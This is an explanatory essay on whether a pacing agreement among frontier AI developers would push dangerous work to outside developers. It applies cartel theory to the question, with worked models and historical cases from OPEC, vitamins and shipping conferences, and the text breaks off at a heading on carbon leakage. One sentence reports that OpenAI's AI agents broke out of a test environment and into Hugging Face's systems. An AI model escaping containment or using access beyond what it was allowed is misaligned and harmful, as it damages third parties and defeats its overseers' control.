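# Outsiders and restraint among frontier AI developers: whether a slowdown by the leaders moves the work elsewhere

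## The proposals to slow down and the argument about outsiders

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026, the heads of several of them said publicly that the work was moving too fast for anyone to make it safe, and that the leading developers should slow down together. The most common objection is that rival companies, Chinese laboratories, state projects and groups that publish their models for anyone to run might carry on while the leaders held back. A slowdown would then change who does the dangerous work but do little to reduce it. Economists have long studied a similar problem in cartels, which can lose business to firms that stay out of them.

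### The leaders and the ways they could hold back

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability any developer has reached at a given time. The incumbents are the few developers at or very near it, in 2026 chiefly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Observers disagree about which developers belong in this group. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto in September put only Anthropic and OpenAI at the front and thought the rest would struggle to catch them. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says the latest ranks first on an outside index of coding agents.

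Restraint means any deliberate limit on how fast a developer advances capability or releases models. The mildest form is to finish a model and delay its release. A developer can also start its training runs later or give its researchers less computing power. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes two versions that a government could impose on all companies. Under a checkpoint, a developer whose model shows a dangerous ability, such as great skill at hacking, must prove that it can control the model before making it any stronger. A speed limit could, for instance, cap the computing power that may go into a single model and raise the cap slowly. The strictest form is a full pause, in which nobody trains a model more powerful than today's best. Rodriguez points out that people could still use existing models during a pause.

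These forms differ in what they slow. Delaying training holds back the frontier itself, but a company that only delays a release may keep using the model internally, including for research on its successor, so the frontier can keep advancing out of public view. Most of the 2026 proposals aim for what their supporters call pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

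### The proposals of 2026

No company has much reason to slow down alone. Every week that one holds back, Rodriguez writes, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer to tighten security and run more tests on a model called Astra, but she considers that a rare exception. The public proposals are mostly attempts to get several developers to slow down together.

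On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, which do not yet exist. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* likens this pressure to the prisoner's dilemma,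 in which each party does best by defecting although all would gain from cooperating.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three unstated claims in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that automating it would carry serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. None of these claims is about developers who would refuse to take part, though a request for an international effort presupposes that such developers exist.

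On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should start slowing the growth of capability now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that he feared what a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do once it was more capable. In his plan, each frontier company first gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once. Frontier companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce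 the danger.

He also limited the second step. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that democracies can slow only as far as the US lead over China allows, because past that point Chinese projects would move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He therefore proposes lengthening the lead. The Indian Express lists the means he favours: export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and against remote use of foreign data centres, protection from theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). He argues that a longer lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with Beijing later. In making the best-known proposal to slow down, he thus already accepts much of the objection about outsiders.

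The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI (which some sources call SpaceXAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judges that neither reply amounts to support for the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies have enough reason to fix their own models because customers will not buy a dangerous product.

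Governments responded less favorably. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to hold China down. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

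Washington did support an agreement on safety controls. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, in training and in use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee receive the reports and ensure that faults are fixed. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) leaves open the possibility of later laws. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing. They also set no limit on speed, so a company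 can meet every term and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also limit the pace of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the limits. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not pass them without matching improvements in safety. The law would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones.

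Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that the company has also adopted its own 14-day waiting period. According to the article, a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump can veto it.

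Some critics want stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the US lead is longer than Amodei says and that concern about China is a weaker objection to a pause than Amodei suggests.

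### Why people compare agreed restraint with a cartel

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to hold back output or keep prices up. An outsider is a developer of any size, in any country, that is not bound by a given agreement to hold back. In the economic theory of cartels, the competitive fringe consists of the firms outside the cartel. These firms take the cartel's price as given and sell as much as is profitable at that price, so they grow when the cartel's restraint pushes the price up.

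The people who propose pacing say they want safety, and nothing in their plans concerns prices. The comparison with a cartel comes partly from the Sherman Act, the founding statute of US competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to cut their joint output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look at the effect on output before the declared purpose. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the exchange of public statements that followed Amodei's essay was an illegal agreement. The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has called the request for an exemption from competition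 law a pretext for building a cartel.

An agreement to slow technical progress can count as a restriction even if it doesn't fix prices. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing, after working together on emissions technology, not to do better than the law required. Lawyers disagree about how the law would treat such agreements in AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and that the law protects them.

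An agreement to slow down also resembles a cartel economically, because members of both give up something that outsiders are free to take. But a cartel that loses some sales to outsiders may still earn more than its members would by competing. An agreement to slow down for safety has failed, at least in part, if an outsider builds the dangerous system on the old schedule, even if every member keeps its word. Amodei himself rejects self-regulation, arguing that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

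It can be hard to say who counts as an outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the Accord, so all six are insiders on audits and board committees. They acknowledge no agreement on speed, and their conduct differs. Anthropic has postponed a training run. OpenAI released two new models in November. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that at about the same time OpenAI proposed a way to measure pace, based on how well models predict text during pretraining. Google released its run of Gemini models after its AI chief had backed Amodei's essay. Zuckerberg praised the Accord but never endorsed a slowdown, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips that others use for training.

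If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a speed limit, Google, Meta and xAI would be outsiders to it even though they have signed a safety accord. A Chinese laboratory or a new company that has signed nothing would also be outside the limit but, unlike those three, would not have agreed to the audits either.

### The argument in five premises

In public debate, people usually state the argument very briefly, as in Leavy's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Axios reports that American developers and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify) are closing the gap. In full, the argument has five premises.

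1. Some capable developers will stay outside any agreement to slow down. They may be foreign, or too small for the rules to cover, or simply unwilling.
2. These outsiders will not slow down when the members do. They may keep to their own pace, or they may speed up because customers, investors and researchers are now easier to win.
3. They have the chips, money and skill to reach the frontier, or can get them in time.
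4. They can reach it without the members' new work to learn from. Followers learn from a leader's publications, from staff who change employers, and from distillation and theft, and a leader that slows down produces less for them to learn from.
5. What the outsiders build would be at least as dangerous as what the members would have built.

The conclusion is that restraint moves frontier work to other developers instead of reducing it.

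The slogan about a gift to China contains only the first two premises, but it also depends on the other three. Premises 2 to 5 must also all be true of the same developer, or of a group that pools its work. It is not enough for one outsider to have the chips, another to have the will and a third to be careless about safety.

People who make the argument also mean different things by "moves". Some mean that restraint causes outsiders to do extra work, as when a cartel's high price leads an outsider to drill another well. Others mean only that outsiders go on as before and in time overtake the developers who slowed down. The drawback is then that the lead passes to developers who never agreed to any limit.

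## How outsiders gain when a cartel holds back

The claim that restraint causes outsiders to do extra work comes from the economics of cartels. Economists can estimate the extra work if they know how customers and outsiders respond to a higher price. The claim that outsiders simply carry on and overtake the leaders is about relative speed, which cartel theory barely covers.

### The dominant-firm model

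Economists usually start from the dominant-firm model, also called price leadership. One large firm, or a group acting as one, sets the price, and the remaining firms, called the fringe, each sell too little to affect it. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) sets out a version that much later work builds on. In this version, all firms make the same product and have the same costs, customers buy less as the price rises, and each further unit costs a firm more to make than the last.

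The cartel first works out how much the outsiders would sell at each possible price, which is called the fringe supply. An outsider keeps producing as long as one more unit costs less than the price, so outsiders sell more when the price is higher. The cartel subtracts the fringe supply from the total that customers would buy at each price. The remainder, called the residual demand, is the amount the cartel can sell itself. It then picks the price that earns it the most, as a monopolist would if the residual demand were the whole market.

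When a cartel raises its price, some customers stop buying and others switch to outsiders. The cartel therefore charges less than a monopolist would, but still more than competition would allow. Outsiders whose costs are below that price can sell at a profit. The cartel's members maintain this "price umbrella" by selling less than they could, and outsiders benefit from it without limiting their own sales.

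### A worked example

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units when the price is P. The cartel's members can make any quantity at a cost of 20 per unit. The outsiders together supply s(P − 20) units when the price is above 20, and nothing otherwise. Above 20, they supply s more units for each rise of 1 in the price, so s measures how readily they expand. If the members competed with one another, the price would fall to 20, and customers would buy 80 units, all from the members.

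If the members form a cartel, their residual demand is 100 − P − s(P − 20). Let m be the margin on each unit, P − 20. The cartel's profit is then m × (80 − (1 + s)m), which is largest when m = 40/(1 + s). At that margin the cartel sells 40 units whatever the value of s, and its profit is 1600/(1 + s).

| s | Price | Cartel's sales | Outsiders' sales | Cartel's profit | Outsiders' profit | Leakage rate |
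|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fringe) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 40 | 13.3 | 1067 | 178 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 40 | 26.7 | 533 | 178 | 2/3 |

This cartel's sales never change, so outsiders hurt it only by lowering the price it can charge. Outsiders can also reduce their own profit by expanding too readily. Their combined profit, 800s/(1 + s)², peaks at 200 when s is 1 and then falls because their extra supply lowers the price.

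The leakage rate is the extra activity by outsiders that restraint causes, as a share of the activity the members gave up. Here the members cut their sales from 80 to 40 and the outsiders add 40s/(1 + s), so the leakage rate is s/(1 + s). When s is 2, outsiders replace two thirds of what the members gave up, and total sales fall by only 13.3 units instead of 40.

The leakage rate does not depend on why the members hold back or by how much. If they gave up only 10 units, for safety reasons, the price would rise by 10/(1 + s) and outsiders would again replace s/(1 + s) of the cut. The rate does depend on how customers respond to the price. If they buy d fewer units when the price rises by 1, the rate becomes s/(d + s). Customers who badly need the product hardly cut their purchases (d is small), so outsiders replace most of what the members give up.

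Outsiders may also have higher costs than the members. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Figure 2*, an archived drawing of the model, the fringe starts to supply only at a price above the dominant firm's cost. Suppose the outsiders' cheapest unit costs 40, so that they supply 2(P − 40). The cartel then does best by charging exactly 40. It sells 60 units, the outsiders sell none, and the leakage rate is zero. Without the threat of outside supply, the cartel would have charged 60, so outsiders can limit how far a cartel holds back even when they sell nothing.

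### How much market power outsiders leave

A general formula gives the cartel's markup, which is the part of the price that exceeds its cost:

(P − cost) / P = (cartel share) / (demand elasticity + fringe share × fringe supply elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Both elasticities here are written as positive numbers. Weisman (2011), in *Effective Market Shares and Antitrust*, credits the economist Saving with pioneering this measure of market power and Landes and Posner with making it popular.

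The formula follows from the rule for a monopolist, whose markup equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. Capuano (2005) notes in *Abuse of Competitive Fringe* that the same rule holds for residual demand, which is the demand left to the cartel after outsiders have made their sales. When the cartel raises its price, it loses both the purchases that customers drop and the sales that outsiders pick up, and these losses are proportionally larger for a cartel with a small share of the market. The elasticity of residual demand is therefore the formula's denominator divided by the cartel's share.

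In the example with s = 0.5, the cartel sells 40 of 53.3 units, a share of 0.75. The demand elasticity is 46.7/53.3, or 0.875, and the fringe supply elasticity is 46.7/26.7, or 1.75. The formula gives a markup of 0.75/(0.875 + 0.25 × 1.75) = 0.57, which matches the direct calculation, 26.7/46.7. With s = 2, both calculations give 0.40.

Market share alone is thus a poor guide to how much a cartel can achieve. Outsiders already running at full capacity have a supply elasticity near zero, so the last term of the formula almost disappears. They still earn more on each unit as the price rises, but they cannot replace the output the members hold back.

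### Who joins and who stays out

The discussion so far has assumed that the cartel's membership is fixed. In practice, firms choose whether to join, and outsiders do better than members. In *On the Stability of Collusion*, d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986) quote the economist George Stigler's 1950 remark that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

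d'Aspremont and colleagues proved this for the dominant-firm model. An outsider could copy a member's output, sell at the same price and earn the same profit. But at that output one more unit still costs less to make than it sells for, so the outsider produces more and earns more. Members do better than they would under competition, and each member's profit rises as the cartel grows. The outsiders nevertheless take a disproportionate share of the gains.

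It might seem to follow that every member would leave. But a departure also lowers the price, and the firm that leaves has to sell at the lower price. Let M(k) be each member's profit in a cartel of k firms, and O(k) each outsider's profit. A cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: O(k − 1) ≤ M(k). A member that left would earn no more outside the smaller cartel than it earns now.
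- External stability: M(k + 1) ≤ O(k). An outsider that joined would earn no more inside the larger cartel than it earns now.

When the number of firms is finite, there is always at least one cartel size at which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which has no reason to leave because it can always choose the competitive price. If no outsider wants to join, this cartel meets both conditions. If one does, a member of a two-firm cartel must earn more than an outsider to a one-firm cartel, so no member of the two-firm cartel wants to leave. The same reasoning applies at each larger size, until either no outsider wants to join or the cartel includes the whole industry and no outsiders remain.

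The argument fails if there are infinitely many tiny firms. One firm's exit then has no effect on the price, so every member gains by leaving and no cartel is stable.

A stable cartel may still be too small to achieve much. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, n firms face a demand of n(1 − P), and it costs a firm q²/2 to make q units. If there are four or more firms, the only stable cartel has three members. With ten firms, this cartel raises the price by just 2.3% above the competitive level. Each member earns 2.3% more than under competition, and each outsider 4.7% more. A fourth firm that joined would earn 4.2% more than under competition, less than it already earns outside. All ten firms together could raise their profits by a third, but any one of them could then leave and earn 57% more than under competition. They left open whether stable cartels generally shrink in this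 way in larger industries.

Real cartels, too, often cover only part of an industry. Drawing on surveys of cartel cases, von Auer and Pham (2023) report in *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry* that illegal cartels usually face some outside competitors and have to adjust as firms enter and leave.

### A few large outsiders

An outsider that supplies a tenth or a fifth of the market knows that its output affects the price. Economists often study such industries with Cournot's model, in which each firm chooses a quantity and treats the other firms' quantities as fixed. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds used this model to examine what happens when some of the firms combine, in *Losses from Merger* (1980), a working paper that became the journal article *Losses From Horizontal Merger* in 1983.

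If five equal firms all compete, facing the same demand (100 − P) and unit cost (20) as before, each sells 13.3 units and earns 178.

| Firms that combine | Their joint profit before | Their joint profit after | Each outsider's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 356 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 533 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 711 | 711 | 711 |
| 5 | 889 | 1600 | none left outside |

When three of five firms combine, their joint profit falls by a quarter, while each of the two outsiders more than doubles its own. When four combine, their joint profit stays the same, and the one outsider's profit quadruples.

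The loss comes entirely from the outsiders' response. If the outsiders kept their output unchanged, the three firms would cut theirs from 40 units to 26.7 and raise their joint profit from 533 to 711. But the higher price leads the outsiders to expand, and the three firms then cut back further. They end up selling 20 units instead of 40, while each outsider sells 20 instead of 13.3. The outsiders replace two thirds of the cut, and in general m outsiders replace m/(m + 1) of it.

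Salant and colleagues showed that, with straight-line demand and constant unit costs, less than 80% of the firms in an industry always lose by combining. The break-even share is lowest, at exactly 80%, in an industry of five firms. It is higher in larger industries, and even 98% of the firms can lose by combining if the industry is large enough. The result is weaker when unit costs rise with output, partly because outsiders then find it harder to expand.

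The combined firm loses here because it ignores the outsiders' response when it picks its output. Salant and colleagues point out that a firm that moved first and foresaw the response would never lose by combining. Shaffer's *Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe* works out that case. The arithmetic is the same as in the dominant-firm example above, with s equal to the number of outsiders. If four of the five firms form the cartel, the price is 40, each member earns 200 and the outsider earns 400. A member that left would earn only 178, and the outsider would earn only 320 if it joined, so the cartel is stable. In industries with many firms, Shaffer's stable cartel includes just over half of them.

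The order of moves is therefore decisive in these models. *Does cartel leadership facilitate collusion?* reports that when firms choose how much to produce and compete only once, a stable cartel exists only if the cartel moves first. The leading AI developers could move first by announcing a limit that everyone can see and believe. If outsiders doubted the limit would hold, they would have less reason to plan around it.

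### Cases that change the result

The test for stability assumes that a firm thinks only one step ahead. Suppose five of the ten firms in d'Aspremont's example form a cartel, so that each member earns 6.7% more than under competition. A member that left would earn 8.5% more, as long as the other four stayed together. But a cartel of four is not stable either. If a second member left, the first would earn only 4.7% more than under competition, which is less than if it had stayed. A member that foresees this has a reason to stay, so cartels larger than the one-step test allows can hold together.

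Products may also differ, so customers do not move freely between suppliers. Posada (2001), in *Leadership Cartels in Industries with Differentiated Products*, measures how alike the products are with a number d, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). The cartel again moves first. If firms choose quantities and k of the n firms form a cartel, outsiders earn more than members only when k is greater than (2 + d(n − 1))/2. If the cartel is smaller than that, outsiders earn less than they would without one.

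This exception has limited relevance to restraint, because such a small cartel does not hold back. In the five-firm example, two firms that move first together increase their sales from 26.7 units to 40, which lowers the price from 33.3 to 30 and leaves the outsiders worse off. All the stable cartels Posada calculated were large enough for outsiders to gain. With 15 firms and d at 0.8, for instance, the threshold is 6.6 and the stable cartel has seven members. If firms set prices instead of quantities, outsiders always earn more than members.

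An outsider may be better at the work than the members are. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012), in *Cooperation in the Presence of an Advantaged Outsider*, study a group of at least four equal firms that cooperate while a single firm with lower costs stays out. The outsider always gains from their cooperation. Suppose four members each have a unit cost of 0.2, the outsider's is zero, and the price is 1 minus total output. Cooperation then raises the outsider's profit from 0.09 to 0.16 and leaves each member's at 0.01. The outsider's extra output replaces half of what the members cut, and under these assumptions it would do so whatever the difference in cost.

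The outsider's advantage can affect whether the group stays together. Members deter cheating by threatening to flood the market for one period before returning to cooperation. This arrangement is harder to sustain in a larger group. In a small group, it is also harder to sustain when the members' cost disadvantage is larger, because they lose more while carrying out the punishment.

Capuano argues that outsiders can help hold a cartel together. In his model, two leading firms agree on a price, and every firm's costs rise with output. Suppose demand is 100 − P and q units cost q²/2 to make. Without outsiders, the leaders charge 60 and earn 1000 each. A leader that charged slightly less would have to serve every customer, which would raise its costs, but it would still earn 1600, so both are tempted to cheat. With three outsiders, the agreed price is 18.75 and each leader earns only 156, but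 neither would gain by undercutting the other, because the extra sales would cost as much as they brought in.

His result requires that a firm that cuts its price serve every customer who comes. If the leaders have constant unit costs, outsiders do not affect how easily the agreement holds. The result also concerns cheating on price, which brings in customers at once. A developer that secretly broke a limit on training would attract no extra customers until it released something, so it would not face the cost that deters cheating in this model.

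### What must hold for the model to fit AI

**Outsiders must be able to expand.** In the example, s stands for everything outsiders can add when business improves. For an AI developer, that means chips, electricity, researchers and money. If outsiders have no spare chips, the leakage rate is close to zero at first, although higher earnings may pay for more chips later.

The smooth supply curve is also doubtful for AI. Capuano explains that a price-taking fringe has a definite supply at each price only if its costs rise with output. An AI developer has to pay for a whole training run before it can sell the model, and serving one more customer then costs comparatively little. It may therefore respond to a slowdown in a jump, training no large model until the expected income seems to cover the cost of a whole run. A leakage rate measured during a mild slowdown could badly underestimate the leakage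 from a stricter one.

Outsiders may also gain more over time in AI than in some other industries. d'Aspremont and colleagues mention models of cartels in exhaustible resources, where outsiders with equal reserves use up their stocks first and leave the cartel with a monopoly. An AI developer's skill, by contrast, probably grows as it trains models.

The harder it is for customers to switch suppliers, the less outsiders gain from the members' restraint. The basic model assumes that all firms sell the same thing. Some users of AI can change supplier within minutes, but others have built their software around one company's models or aren't allowed to send their data to a foreign company. Customers who need a frontier model can't replace it with an older one, however cheap it is.

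**Outsiders gain only if restraint raises the price or leaves demand unmet.** Whether it does depends largely on the form of the restraint. The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would limit how a company uses a new model in its own research but would not stop it from selling the model, so the wait might not raise prices. A developer that gave less computing power to training could use the spare chips to serve more customers, and its prices might fall. Outsiders would then find it harder to make money.

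When the leaders slow development, customers are affected only later, when a model they would otherwise have had is not yet available. Delaying a release affects them at once. An outsider can meet the unmet demand only if it has a model about as good as the missing one, or can build one before the leaders release theirs.

Outsiders might also win many customers with models well below the frontier. In the worked example, a unit an outsider sells replaces a unit the cartel withheld, and the two count equally. With AI, customers can move to outsiders without any frontier work moving. The lost sales would matter for safety only if the outsiders spent the income on reaching the frontier and could get there.

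## What outsiders did to real cartels, treaties and research moratoria

In the dominant-firm model, the damage outsiders do depends on how readily they expand. In real cases, they may hardly expand for years and then grow quickly. Their growth depends largely on how long new capacity takes to build, what it costs, and whether they must first learn from the members. When restraint is meant to prevent harm, it also matters whether outsiders would suffer that harm themselves.

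### How often outsiders end a cartel

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared studies of cartels going back to the nineteenth century and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, but many others lasted between five and ten, and a few lasted for decades. Many economists had once expected cartels to collapse quickly because their members would cheat.

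In four samples of international cartels, new entrants or substitute products contributed to between 16% and 41% of the breakups. The lowest figure comes from cartels of the 1920s and 1930s, many of which ended with the outbreak of the Second World War. Levenstein and Suslow also examined 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries that historians and economists had studied closely. Entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of these episodes. Disputes over sharing the market ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth.

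Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. The authorities ended about four fifths of them, often after a member had confessed in exchange for leniency. Of the 13 known to have collapsed on their own, six did so because members cheated and seven because outsiders were growing. Those seven had lasted an average of 6.4 years.

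Counts like these can understate what outsiders do. The French company Rhône-Poulenc told the European Commission about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but kept quiet about another in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on the price, because Monsanto had refused to join and had grown with a new liquid version of the product. A breakup like this counts as the work of the authorities, although an outsider had already made the cartel hardly worth keeping.

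The samples have other weaknesses. Most contain only cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records, so they probably miss many short-lived ones. Some cartels also formally continue long after they have stopped affecting prices. None of these percentages measures the leakage rate, which is the share of the members' lost output that outsiders replaced.

### Oil from 1973 to 1986

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a cartel of governments, so the surveys above leave it out. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that the real price of crude oil more than tripled in 1973–74. The economist Milton Friedman predicted that OPEC could not hold the price at $10 a barrel for long, even if the Arab producers cut their output to zero.

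Supply from outside OPEC grew slowly for about three years, until 1976, and then Mexico, the North Sea and many small producers added substantial amounts. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Global Surplus Crude Oil Production Capacity 1970–2021* (2022) puts outsiders' spare capacity at no more than 540,000 barrels a day in any year of that period. To produce much more, they had to develop new fields, often offshore or in the Arctic. Companies had found the oil of Alaska and the North Sea in the late 1960s, so some of this growth would have come without OPEC's high price.

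The real price of oil doubled again in 1979–80, and this time OPEC ended up selling much less. Between 1980 and 1985 outsiders raised their output by 15%, even though the real price was already falling. Over roughly the same period, demand for OPEC's oil fell by about 12 million barrels a day, while world demand fell by only 5 to 7 million. The difference suggests that outsiders replaced two fifths to three fifths of the oil OPEC stopped selling. This is only a rough guide to the leakage rate, because it also counts output from the fields already under development.

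Every OPEC member cut its output by at least a fifth between 1979 and 1985, but Saudi Arabia cut the most. It produced more than 10 million barrels a day from October 1980 to August 1981. By August 1985, according to Oil & Gas 360's *The 1980s*, it was producing 2.3 million. In spring 1985, a CIA assessment warned that budget trouble might lead the Saudis to stop cutting.

After years of failing to get other OPEC members to keep to their quotas, Saudi Arabia raised output to win back its share of the market. The average price of OPEC crude fell from $23.29 a barrel in December 1985 to $9.85 the following July. Saudi revenue fell only slightly, because larger sales made up for most of the lower price. Most other OPEC members lost heavily, and Mexico, which was outside OPEC, cut its output as the price fell.

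Experts at first overestimated the outsiders and later underestimated them. Gately recalls that analysts in 1974–75 expected too large a response from them. In 1980–81 a Stanford forum compared ten leading models of the oil market, and nine of them underestimated how much outsiders could add to supply in the next few years. A forecast based on three years of little response from outsiders would have missed most of what they did over the next ten.

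Oil producers outside a cartel also benefit when it raises prices. During the price slump of 1998–99, Mexico, Norway, Oman and Russia promised to cut production alongside OPEC, according to Offshore Engineer's *OPEC and How it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes*.

### OPEC and American shale

Shale producers can respond to price changes much faster than the developers of North Sea fields could, because a shale well has a short life and its owner must keep drilling new ones. By 2014, shale had been steadily increasing the supply from outside OPEC for several years. That November, with the price already falling, OPEC declined to cut output. Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to an average of about $50 in 2015.

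*OPEC vs US shale* (Behar and Ritz, 2016) explains the decision with a version of the dominant-firm model. OPEC can keep the price high and let its highest-cost rival stay in the market, or it can produce enough to push the price down to that rival's cost, which shuts the rival down.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at price P. Each unit costs OPEC 10 to produce and shale producers 30, and other outsiders always sell 20 units. If shale producers can supply 5 units, OPEC earns 1,056 by tolerating them and 1,000 by driving them out, so it tolerates them. It produces 32.5 units, and the price is 42.5. If shale producers can supply 10 units, tolerating them would earn OPEC only 900, so it drives them out by raising its output to 50 units, which lowers the price to 30.

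Outsiders can grow until members give up much of their restraint, and the leakage rate doesn't capture this damage. Behar and Ritz fitted their model to market data and found that it predicted OPEC would tolerate outsiders up to 2014 and fight for market share afterward. They don't claim to have ruled out political motives. American oil output dipped in 2016 but passed 12 million barrels a day in 2019, after OPEC and Russia had gone back to cutting theirs.

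### Vitamins and citric acid

Among these cartel cases, outsiders expanded fastest in vitamins. European and Japanese companies ran separate cartels for different vitamins during the 1990s, and growing Chinese exports were the main reason those in vitamins B1, B2 and B6 ended. Levenstein and Suslow report that China's share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Roche, a leading member, told the European Commission that by the first half of 1994 the companies had recognized that their agreement could not survive the imports.

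Chinese manufacturers did not need new inventions from the cartel members. Chemists had first synthesized vitamin B6 in 1939. For vitamin C, where a similar cartel lasted from 1991 to 1995, researchers in China had developed a good two-step fermentation process in the 1970s, and Roche had bought rights to it in the 1980s. By 2001 Chinese companies supplied about 60% of the world's vitamin C.

The citric acid cartel ran from July 1991 to June 1995. Senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", set its policy, and "the sherpas" below them compared monthly sales. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. These rules could not restrain a producer who had never joined, and Levenstein and Suslow report that the cartel sought antidumping protection, meaning duties on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap.

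### Shipping lines and the price of keeping outsiders out

Some cartels have lasted half a century while rivals kept trying to enter. From the 1870s, shipping lines formed cartels called conferences, which fixed freight rates on particular routes. Levenstein and Suslow count three that lasted between 50 and 54 years and charged close to what a monopolist would have.

British shipping cartels, known as conferences, survived by attacking some newcomers and admitting others. The economist Fiona Scott Morton studied 47 attempts to enter their markets. In a typical price war, the members halved their rates for about three months, but only to the ports the newcomer served, so they could keep charging high prices on the rest of their business. They drove out small and poorly financed entrants most easily. They also offered lower rates to customers who shipped only with them. The cartels were legal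 for much of this period, so their members could do all this openly.

Such tactics are common. Of the 81 modern cartels, 36% took deliberate steps against outsiders, for instance by buying them up, refusing to license technology to them or starting price wars. AI developers who hold back for safety could refuse to share technology with an outsider without breaking their own agreement, but they could not copy a price war. A price war works because the members suddenly supply more, and the equivalent for AI developers would be to release stronger models, which they had agreed not to do.

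### Carbon leakage

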